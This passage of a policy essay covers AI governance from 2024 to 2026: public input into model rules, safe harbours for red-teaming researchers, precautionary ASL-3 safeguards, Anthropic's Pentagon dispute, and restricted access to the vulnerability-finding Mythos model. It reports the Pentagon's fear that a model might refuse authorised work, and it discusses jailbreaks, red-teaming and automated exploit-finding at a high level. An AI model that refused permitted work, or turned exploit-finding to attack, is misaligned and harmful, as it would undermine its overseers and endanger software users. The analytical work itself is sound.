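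OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 teams applied for grants and that a committee of OpenAI staff and outside experts chose ten. One of the ten, Collective Dialogues, developed guidelines that won more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans, even on vaccine information. But each of its sessions included a few people who thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and majority voting overrode them. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, and some found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. A single online survey therefore gives a lasting rule little authority. The grants produced prototypes rather than changes to a model, and OpenAI set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build on the prototypes.

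In August 2025 that work led to changes in the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). Each person ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, and explained the rankings, without reading the Spec. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec, and found that people agreed with the model about 80% of the time.

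That figure may overstate how far the participants agreed with the Spec. OpenAI acknowledged that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, so it may have agreed with the participants for reasons unrelated to the Spec. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, partly with the help of a reasoning model, and the company decided which to adopt in internal reviews. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Many participants also wanted more political content tailored to individuals, which OpenAI declined, and erotica for consenting adults, which it put off.

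OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling the participants, at least on political content. They judged one conversation at a time and had no reason to consider what would happen if someone used the model to manipulate millions of voters. But OpenAI did not show them the final proposals. It also said it was less likely to accept changes to rules that ranked higher in the Spec's order of priority, so the public had the least influence over the most fundamental rules.

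In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released about 15,000 criteria from the same study for what makes an answer good or bad. Participants wrote many of the criteria, which the researchers said represented the participants' views and not OpenAI's. When the researchers used the criteria to score new answers, the scores matched the group's combined ranking about 75% of the time. But people preferred the higher-scoring of two answers only a little over 60% of the time, so even a detailed record of what a group wants is a poor guide to what any one member wants.

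Anthropic and OpenAI each learned from the public consultations and changed a few rules, but neither had promised in advance to accept a result it disliked.

### A safe harbour for researchers

Usage policies also restrict the people who test whether safeguards work. To find out whether a model will help someone build a weapon, a researcher has to ask it for that help, and the request may break the policy.

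Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts over research in the public interest. The image-generator company Midjourney gave no warning or justification when it repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its product had a "visual plagiarism problem". Much of the evidence came from the researchers' own experience and informal conversations with colleagues, and they withheld most details to protect people's anonymity. The paper shows that suspensions happened, but not how often.

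"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed two voluntary commitments for AI companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise those researchers' accounts, and would reinstate any that it had suspended by mistake. A company could not reject research because the findings might hurt its interests, and it could not be the only judge of good faith.

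Longpre and colleagues answered the objection that attackers would call themselves researchers by making protection depend on conduct that others can check afterwards. A researcher would have to report a flaw promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and leave other people's data alone. This works well for most software flaws, but less well if a test produces usable instructions for a weapon, because a researcher later found to have acted in bad faith would still have the instructions.

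They also suggest a safer approach for such research, in which universities or other trusted organisations would vet researchers in advance and be responsible for any misuse of the access they granted. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data.

OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and adopted part of it before publication, extending its existing legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although the exact scope remained unclear. Meta and Anthropic protected only conventional security research and reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, so researchers with embarrassing results had little reason to trust the protection. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support of better protection. In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor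 and Longpre (2024) made the case to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, arguing that without independent research nobody knows whether the AI systems in use are safe.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find security flaws, announced an industry standard for this idea, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. It gives companies shared terms for authorising tests of their AI systems and legally protecting the testers. The trade publication CyberScoop reported that HackerOne meant it to build on the US Justice Department's earlier decision to stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research. The framework is voluntary, so it helps a researcher only if the company whose model she tests has adopted it. A company that promises not to sue her can still close her account, which for many researchers is the more likely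 penalty.

### Acting before proof

In 2025 the results of companies' own safety tests began to determine what users could ask a model. Anthropic had set out the principle in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy defines capability thresholds, and the company must add protections when a model reaches one. A model reaches one of these thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company must also add the protections if it has not determined that a model is far enough below the threshold.

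In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them, but the company had started preparing because it expected that a model soon would, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold for requiring these protections. In one trial, though, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with Opus 4 as with the internet alone, and Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out the danger.

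The decision added safety classifiers that could block exchanges between users and the model. More powerful classifiers searched past conversations for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards. Anthropic exempted some users from the blocking classifiers.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this. It treated the model as High as a precaution, trained it to refuse dangerous requests, and added automated monitoring of conversations about biology.

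The case for acting before a model is proven dangerous is that the harm prevented could far exceed the burden of the safeguards. Let p be the probability that a model could enable a catastrophe, H the harm that safeguards would prevent if it could, and C the burden they place on everyone else. The safeguards are worth having if p × H > C, or equivalently if p > C/H. If H is a thousand times C, a probability above 0.1% is enough, so a company that waited until it was nearly certain would wait far too long. Tests also cannot easily prove that a model is safe, because a model that fails a task may succeed when someone asks more skilfully, and proof that it is dangerous might come only from an attack.

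This is a good argument for the ASL-3 decision, since the protections targeted a narrow set of weapons and most users would rarely run into them. It is too broad as a general rule, because a large enough H can justify almost any restriction. The company also estimates all three quantities, while legitimate users bear much of the burden. A biologist may know far better than Anthropic how much a blocked question slows her work, but the calculation doesn't formally include her estimate.

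Critics object more broadly that the same company writes the threshold, runs the test and judges the result, and they usually worry that it will be lenient with its own product. In these two cases, both companies chose the stricter reading and accepted some inconvenience to customers, which suggests that companies are not always lenient with themselves. But caution can also benefit a company, because rating a model "dangerous" advertises it as powerful, as critics of the GPT-2 decision complained in 2019.

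The company can also change its standard. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic revised the policy on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. The revision narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing a model. That may have been a sensible correction, since few companies can defend against every trusted employee, but Anthropic didn't need anyone outside the company to agree to it.

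Version 3.0, in force from February 2026, provides for external review of Anthropic's risk reports and sets rules for how reviewers are selected and what access they get. Outsiders can therefore examine some of the evidence behind a decision, on terms that Anthropic sets, but the company still decides which requests its models will answer.

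## Early 2026: Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses

In the autumn of 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all restrictions on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but insisted on keeping two, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In response, the department formally designated the company a risk to national security in March 2026.

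### The contract and the two refusals

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and that July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its public one. It permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

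Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those two rules. Safeguards on the commercial models can intervene in a conversation, whereas Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The company also cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. If an officer broke one of the rules, Anthropic would probably never find out. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether the military had used Claude in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. He added that such a use would not have broken either rule.

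For two years the Pentagon did not treat the restrictions as a security problem, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The disagreement began when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a clause allowing it and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services.

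Amodei explained the two refusals in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

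Anthropic is well placed to judge how often its own model makes mistakes, so its argument about reliability deserves considerable weight. It has no comparable expertise on how much surveillance the law should allow. Amodei was giving a political opinion on that question, although many Americans share it.

### Ultimatum and designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By an account that the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, because the second implied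 that the military needed a model that the first implied was too dangerous for it to use.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the terms. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even if it was unrelated to defence.

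The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By then the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies were removing Claude. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

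### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
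| Latest position | Permanently blocked | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin suspended the government's measures in March. In August she ruled that the law was aimed at covert acts and did not cover a supplier that openly insisted on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond before acting.

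In a four-page memorandum setting out the Pentagon's case for the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later conceded that Anthropic had no access to installed models. It argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to install it.

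In April, the Washington court had declined to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave less weight to one company's financial losses than to the danger of a court managing the military's AI supply during a war. In September, the majority upheld the designation. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quoted its finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered authorised. The judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that this law depends on a supplier's actions, not its motives.

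The majority relied partly on Anthropic's ability to train the model and supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Every AI developer has that ability. Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that a law about hostile foreign actors now "presumptively reaches every government contractor". That probably overstates the ruling, because the judges also pointed to restrictions that Anthropic admitted building into Claude and to tasks Claude had refused. But most developers train their models to refuse some tasks, so a secretary of war could use the same reasoning against almost any of them.

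On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). While the ruling stands, the Pentagon can keep Claude off its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies may still use it.

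The military kept using Anthropic's models after the talks collapsed, including to support operations in the Iran war, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cited CNBC. In September the department said it had stopped using the company's products. Michael made a slightly narrower claim on 20 November, telling CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or supply chain work. Anthropic had listed its shares the day before at a value of almost $2 trillion, despite the dispute.

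### Should a company limit an elected government?

Hegseth criticized Anthropic, writing that the president and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Trump accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution.

There is a serious argument against companies restricting lawful military uses. Voters choose the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws that limit the armed forces, and courts can enforce them. A company that prohibits something the law allows replaces the result of that process with the opinion of people voters didn't elect and can't remove. The next supplier might have much worse opinions. A military that relied on several suppliers could be bound by several sets of private rules, none of which Congress had approved.

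Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected to the uncertainty that arises when the military depends on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Michael gave an example from the negotiations, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two rules. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it.

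A commander should not have to call a software company in the middle of an attack, so the Pentagon has good reason to avoid a supplier whose terms require it. Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. "Veto" is therefore a misleading word for Anthropic's position, because the Pentagon could get what it wanted by buying elsewhere. The word would fit better if Claude had no adequate substitute, and the military's continued use of Claude during the Iran war suggests that replacing it was at least inconvenient.

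Amodei's claim that the law lags behind the technology is a more direct answer to the democratic argument. Suppose the law lets an agency buy location records on millions of Americans. A few analysts could study only a small number of those people, but an AI model could work out where all of them worship and which protests they attend. Legislators who allowed the purchase may never have considered this kind of analysis, so its legality doesn't show that voters or their representatives approved of it.

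Even if fixing the law is Congress's job and not a company's, a supplier's refusal does not stop Congress from acting, and Congress could require suppliers to accept all lawful uses. The department's own lawyers are the first to decide what is "lawful", and courts may never review a secret programme. The democratic argument is therefore stronger when Congress has considered and permitted a use than when it has merely failed to prohibit it.

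Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said is illegal, or for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a radio station in Maryland. If so, Anthropic's restrictions on these uses would have made little practical difference to the military, and the two sides were mainly fighting over who had the right to decide what the models could be used for.

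Many of Anthropic's supporters cared less about its restrictions than about the government's punishment of the company. Groups as different as the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute filed briefs on its side, as did 149 former judges and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. Associations of government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. Their fear was reasonable, because Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic went far beyond choosing another vendor. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the ban. If the government can ruin a supplier for insisting on its terms, other suppliers may be less willing to raise doubts about whether their products are safe.

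### What the other suppliers accepted

The Pentagon had already chosen Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok for GenAI.mil. OpenAI announced a further agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In a staff memo that soon leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" reportedly included in that agreement "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just won business that Anthropic had lost.

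The terms the Pentagon demanded of every supplier differ in substance from Anthropic's, though perhaps less than the dispute makes it seem. Both rule out illegal surveillance. In the location records example, Anthropic's policy would probably prohibit the project, while a supplier that had accepted all lawful uses would have no grounds to object. Such a supplier could add its own ban on mass surveillance to the contract, but a ban that covers only what the law already forbids would still allow the project.

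Anthropic's terms were weak on enforcement because they relied on a written promise, and Anthropic had no way to check whether the Pentagon kept it. A technical safeguard controlled by the supplier could restrict the military more in practice than Anthropic's stricter wording did. But the Washington ruling gives suppliers a reason to avoid such safeguards, because the judges counted restrictions built into the model against Anthropic.

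### How each side meets the tests

Anthropic does fairly well on the tests for a legitimate restriction. It explained its reasons at length, in private and in public, and kept the same two rules throughout. The Pentagon got looser terms than other customers, but Anthropic could defend that difference by pointing to the department's lawful responsibilities. Anthropic lost a large customer over the restrictions, which makes a purely commercial motive unlikely, although Michael accused it of using the negotiations for publicity. The department could also switch to another supplier. Anthropic's main weakness is review, since the department could get an exception only by asking Anthropic itself.

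The Pentagon was entitled to set its own requirements and change supplier, and it had good reasons to want predictable tools. The way it made the designation was much harder to defend. Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic, although the department's rules for the first law gave that task to the under secretary for intelligence. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. The government also discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model while maintaining that the company could not be trusted.

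Michael's public account of the terms has not been reliable either. In November he told CNBC that Anthropic prohibited "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", but Lin found that by the end of the negotiations the company was refusing only mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In finding the second designation lawful, the appeals court considered whether the secretary had stayed within his powers and gave him considerable latitude on national security. The ruling does not make the designation legitimate in the wider sense, because a fair-minded contractor could agree that he had stayed within his powers and still object to how he used them.

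### A user with more power than the company

Most people who run into a usage restriction have far fewer options than the Pentagon had. Its officials exchanged draft contract language with Anthropic's chief executive for three months and persuaded him to drop most of the restrictions. When he refused to drop the last two, the president publicly denounced the company, and Hegseth threatened to force it to provide its product.

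Both lawsuits concerned the government's actions against Anthropic. Neither court had to decide whether the company's restrictions were right, and the department never had to ask a judge to overturn them. The First Amendment protects a company from the government but gives customers no similar claim against a private company, so a virologist whose question Claude refuses could not have brought either case.

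Even a government agency outside the dispute had an advantage over an individual user. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the government and its own business partners to make the model suitable for the agency's work.

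## April and May 2026: access to Claude Mythos for selected organisations only

On 7 April 2026, while both lawsuits were under way, Anthropic announced that it would let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had trained that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. This restricted who could use the model at all, whereas the dispute with the Pentagon was over what a customer could do with a model it already had.

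### The model and its first users

Vulnerabilities are mistakes in software that let an attacker crash a machine, steal data or take control. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several vulnerabilities in Linux into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of a computer.

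Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its hacking ability to its skill at programming and reasoning. Any company whose models keep getting better at programming can therefore expect to face the same decision about access.

Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing, whose 11 named partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use across all these organisations and gave $4 million to groups working on open-source software security.

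The announcement described the kind of organisation Anthropic wanted but gave applicants no criteria to check themselves against and no way to contest a rejection. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) came closer to stating a criterion. Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Many worked in power, water and healthcare, sectors mostly missing from the first group. Anthropic also acknowledged that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had them, at most roughly one in a thousand of that number.

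### What the partners found and fixed

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, 45 days after the launch, in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks disclosed 26 vulnerabilities in one day, although it usually discloses fewer than five a month, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*.

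Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The table shows what had happened by 22 May to the flaws rated high or critical.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own count | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real, among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real and still rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
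| Known to have a patch | 75 |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed but less reliable in judging how serious it was. Maintainers had patched only about 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Across all severities, they had patched 97 of 1,596 (6%), according to figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic thought its count missed some patches. But several maintainers said they were short of time, and some asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

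The most prominent sceptic was Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he stressed that the model had found only one vulnerability in curl. He called the hype "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than the tools he already used. Results from one heavily tested program can't outweigh Mozilla's, but they suggest that the benefit varied a lot between projects.

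### The case for a head start

When somebody finds a vulnerability, people who use the software remain exposed until its developer has written a patch and they have installed it. An attacker needs only a working exploit. Suppose Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone on the same day, and an attacker and a developer had both used it to find the same flaw at once. The time for which users are exposed would be:

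exposure = patching time + installation time − attacker's preparation time − head start

Serious flaws that the model found took an average of two weeks to patch. The software industry usually waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, so that people have time to install it. If an attacker needs one day to prepare, the exposure lasts 14 + 45 − 1, or 58 days. Giving the software's developer the model 58 days before attackers get it would reduce the exposure to zero. The one-day figure is an assumption, but it is plausible because the model produced working exploits at the first attempt in more than 83% of cases in Anthropic's tests, as American Banker reported.

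A small group of partners can protect many other people, because a patch for Firefox or Linux helps everyone who installs it. A small group is also easier to vet, and each additional user is another way for the model to reach an attacker. Even with so few partners, reports emerged in April that unauthorised users had got into Mythos, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*.

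Keeping the model from everyone would have wasted the time before other companies had comparable ones. In June Anthropic expected many to have them within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. According to CyberScoop, three security bodies, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, had warned that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm organisations in the near term. Drafting rules for applicants, consulting on them and hearing appeals could easily have taken several of those six to 12 months.

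This is a strong case for withholding the model from the public in April. Even the Stimson Center, a critic of such restrictions, conceded in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that a temporary one may have been right for the first model of its kind. It is a weaker case for the particular list of partners, because the same reasoning applies to any defender who could have patched quickly. A head start also helps only to the extent that people use it to patch, and in open-source software most of that work still had to be done in late May.

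The Stimson Center objected that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and government agencies, and draws money and attention away from making systems more resilient. It cited an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models lag the most advanced ones by only six to nine months, so a restriction cannot last long. The objection about diverted resources doesn't apply very well to Glasswing, since its partners used their access to find and fix flaws. It applies better to the US government, which had proposed cutting $700 million from the budget of its cyber defence agency.

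### Commercial advantage and confidential findings

Access to the model also had commercial value. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, had the model from the start, while many of their competitors had to ask for it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were partners and also offered the model to other participants through their cloud services. Once the free credits ran out, Anthropic would charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Axios observed that selective access lets AI companies make money from dangerous tools while keeping those tools away from criminals.

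Large suppliers also made sense as partners for security reasons, because so many people depend on their software. An outsider therefore can't tell from the list of partners whether commercial ties influenced Anthropic's choices. The partners' advantage would have been easier to defend if they had shared what they learned with everyone else, but at first their contracts restricted this.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, objected in a letter to Amodei, arguing that a large hospital or utility with access should be free to warn smaller ones that run similar software (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *RELEASE*, 2026). Anthropic said Glasswing had never had a specific non-disclosure agreement. It said partners had asked for confidentiality because they feared that attackers would target them (Babu, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings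 with others*).

Anthropic relaxed the terms in May. Partners could now share findings with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, as long as they followed the usual rules for responsible disclosure of flaws. Gottheimer's office presented this as a response to his letter. But Anthropic had started telling partners about the change some days before he made the letter public on 18 May, so it isn't clear how much the letter contributed. Gottheimer had no power to make Anthropic change the contracts, but a member of Congress can get a company's attention in a way that a small hospital can't.

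The change mattered especially to small banks. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, and regional and community banks that use the same software depended on organisations like it to pass on warnings.

### Maintainers and agencies left outside

Stenberg signed a contract for access to Mythos, but weeks passed and he heard only that there had been a hiccup. Eventually he was offered a scan run by somebody else. This seems to have been due to disorganisation rather than a decision to exclude him, but his project, one of the most widely used open-source projects in the world, still had no direct access during the head start.

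Anthropic later made it easier for maintainers to get help. In August it set up a $35 million fund, paid in Claude credits, to support open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). It also began scanning important projects on request. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a curl maintainer applied at the end of October, and on 5 November the project received reports of 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. One of the rejected reports suggested a patch that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

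Stenberg thought the reports were good on the whole, but too long, and that they labelled bugs as vulnerabilities too readily. With the scanning service, Anthropic runs the model and sends its findings to the maintainers, who check them. This helps with finding bugs, which was no longer the hard part. Credits can pay for a model to draft patches, but Stenberg found that most of the fixes still took human effort.

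The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect everything from banks to power plants, also had no access in April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The National Security Agency did, even though it belongs to the Pentagon, which had just designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic may not have been to blame for CISA's lack of access, since it had briefed the agency on the model and the agency had lost more than a third of its staff. CISA got access in June, but without clear guidance from the White House on how to use the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

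### The European Union's wait

All 11 named partners were American. Britain's AI Security Institute was able to test the model early, but the EU's institutions were not, although Europeans rely on much of the same software. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that by 11 May OpenAI was in talks to give the Commission access to one of its own models, while the EU was still pressing Anthropic for access.

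On 29 May Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco, and it then offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Some press reports in early June counted ENISA among the new Glasswing members, but an ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not yet have active access. The EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides also had to settle how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems in return, according to a Financial Times report cited in heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

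The talks took more than three months, partly because the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that Anthropic by then had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. Britain's institute did not get it either. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence. The Commission has since started work on a European plan for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform that it expects to have ready by the end of 2026.

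Anthropic caused only part of this delay, and it had good reason to insist on a secure arrangement. The EU also had good reason to be careful about an American company's access to its systems. But for most of the head start, an agency that serves about 450 million people was still negotiating for access to a tool that private American firms were already using.

### Criteria and politics

With published criteria, ENISA, CISA and Stenberg would have known what they needed to show. But publishing criteria would not have answered the deeper objection that any reasonable criterion for choosing defenders requires political judgements that no company is entitled to make.

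If Anthropic had chosen to help democracies protect themselves, it would have had to decide which governments count as democratic, whom to equip in a country where two governments claim power, and whether to cut off an ally whose leaders were dismantling its courts. It would also have had to decide how to respond to powerful undemocratic states that demanded the same access as their smaller neighbours. A simpler rule, such as helping "credible defenders", only makes these questions harder to see. An American company may consider a firm whose products Americans use the most credible defender, while a citizen of a smaller country may choose the national cybersecurity agency.

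Anthropic's figure of 100 million people shows how a criterion that looks technical can favour some countries over others. Germany has about 84 million inhabitants, so even an attack that cut off power to all of them would not reach the figure. A company that supplies software to many countries could reach it easily. Anthropic did not make the figure a strict requirement, and it is a sensible way to prevent as much harm as possible with few partners. But it accounts only for the number of people affected, not for how badly they would suffer or whether anyone else would protect them.

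The objection is convincing about foreign governments, because skill at building models does not help a company decide which governments deserve protection. It goes too far if it means that Anthropic should have refused to choose. Releasing the model to everyone would have helped attackers everywhere, and releasing it to nobody would have left every country less prepared when rivals caught up. Either decision would also have had political effects, and no public body was ready to make the choice instead. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such projects.

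Just Security considered Anthropic's choice to hold Mythos back reasonable, but was more concerned that a less cautious company could publish the same capabilities for anyone to download. No regulator or government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model. The EU's AI Act obliges developers to reduce serious risks, but it does not specify by how much, and enforcement was not due to begin until August 2026. California's law requires disclosure but gives officials no power to halt a release. People were relieved by Anthropic's decision, but no law protected them. This is a good argument for a legal minimum, though it doesn't count against Anthropic's choice.

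### OpenAI's alternative: verify more people

A week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) described a different approach. OpenAI was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it had started in February, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. The company wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate them over time.

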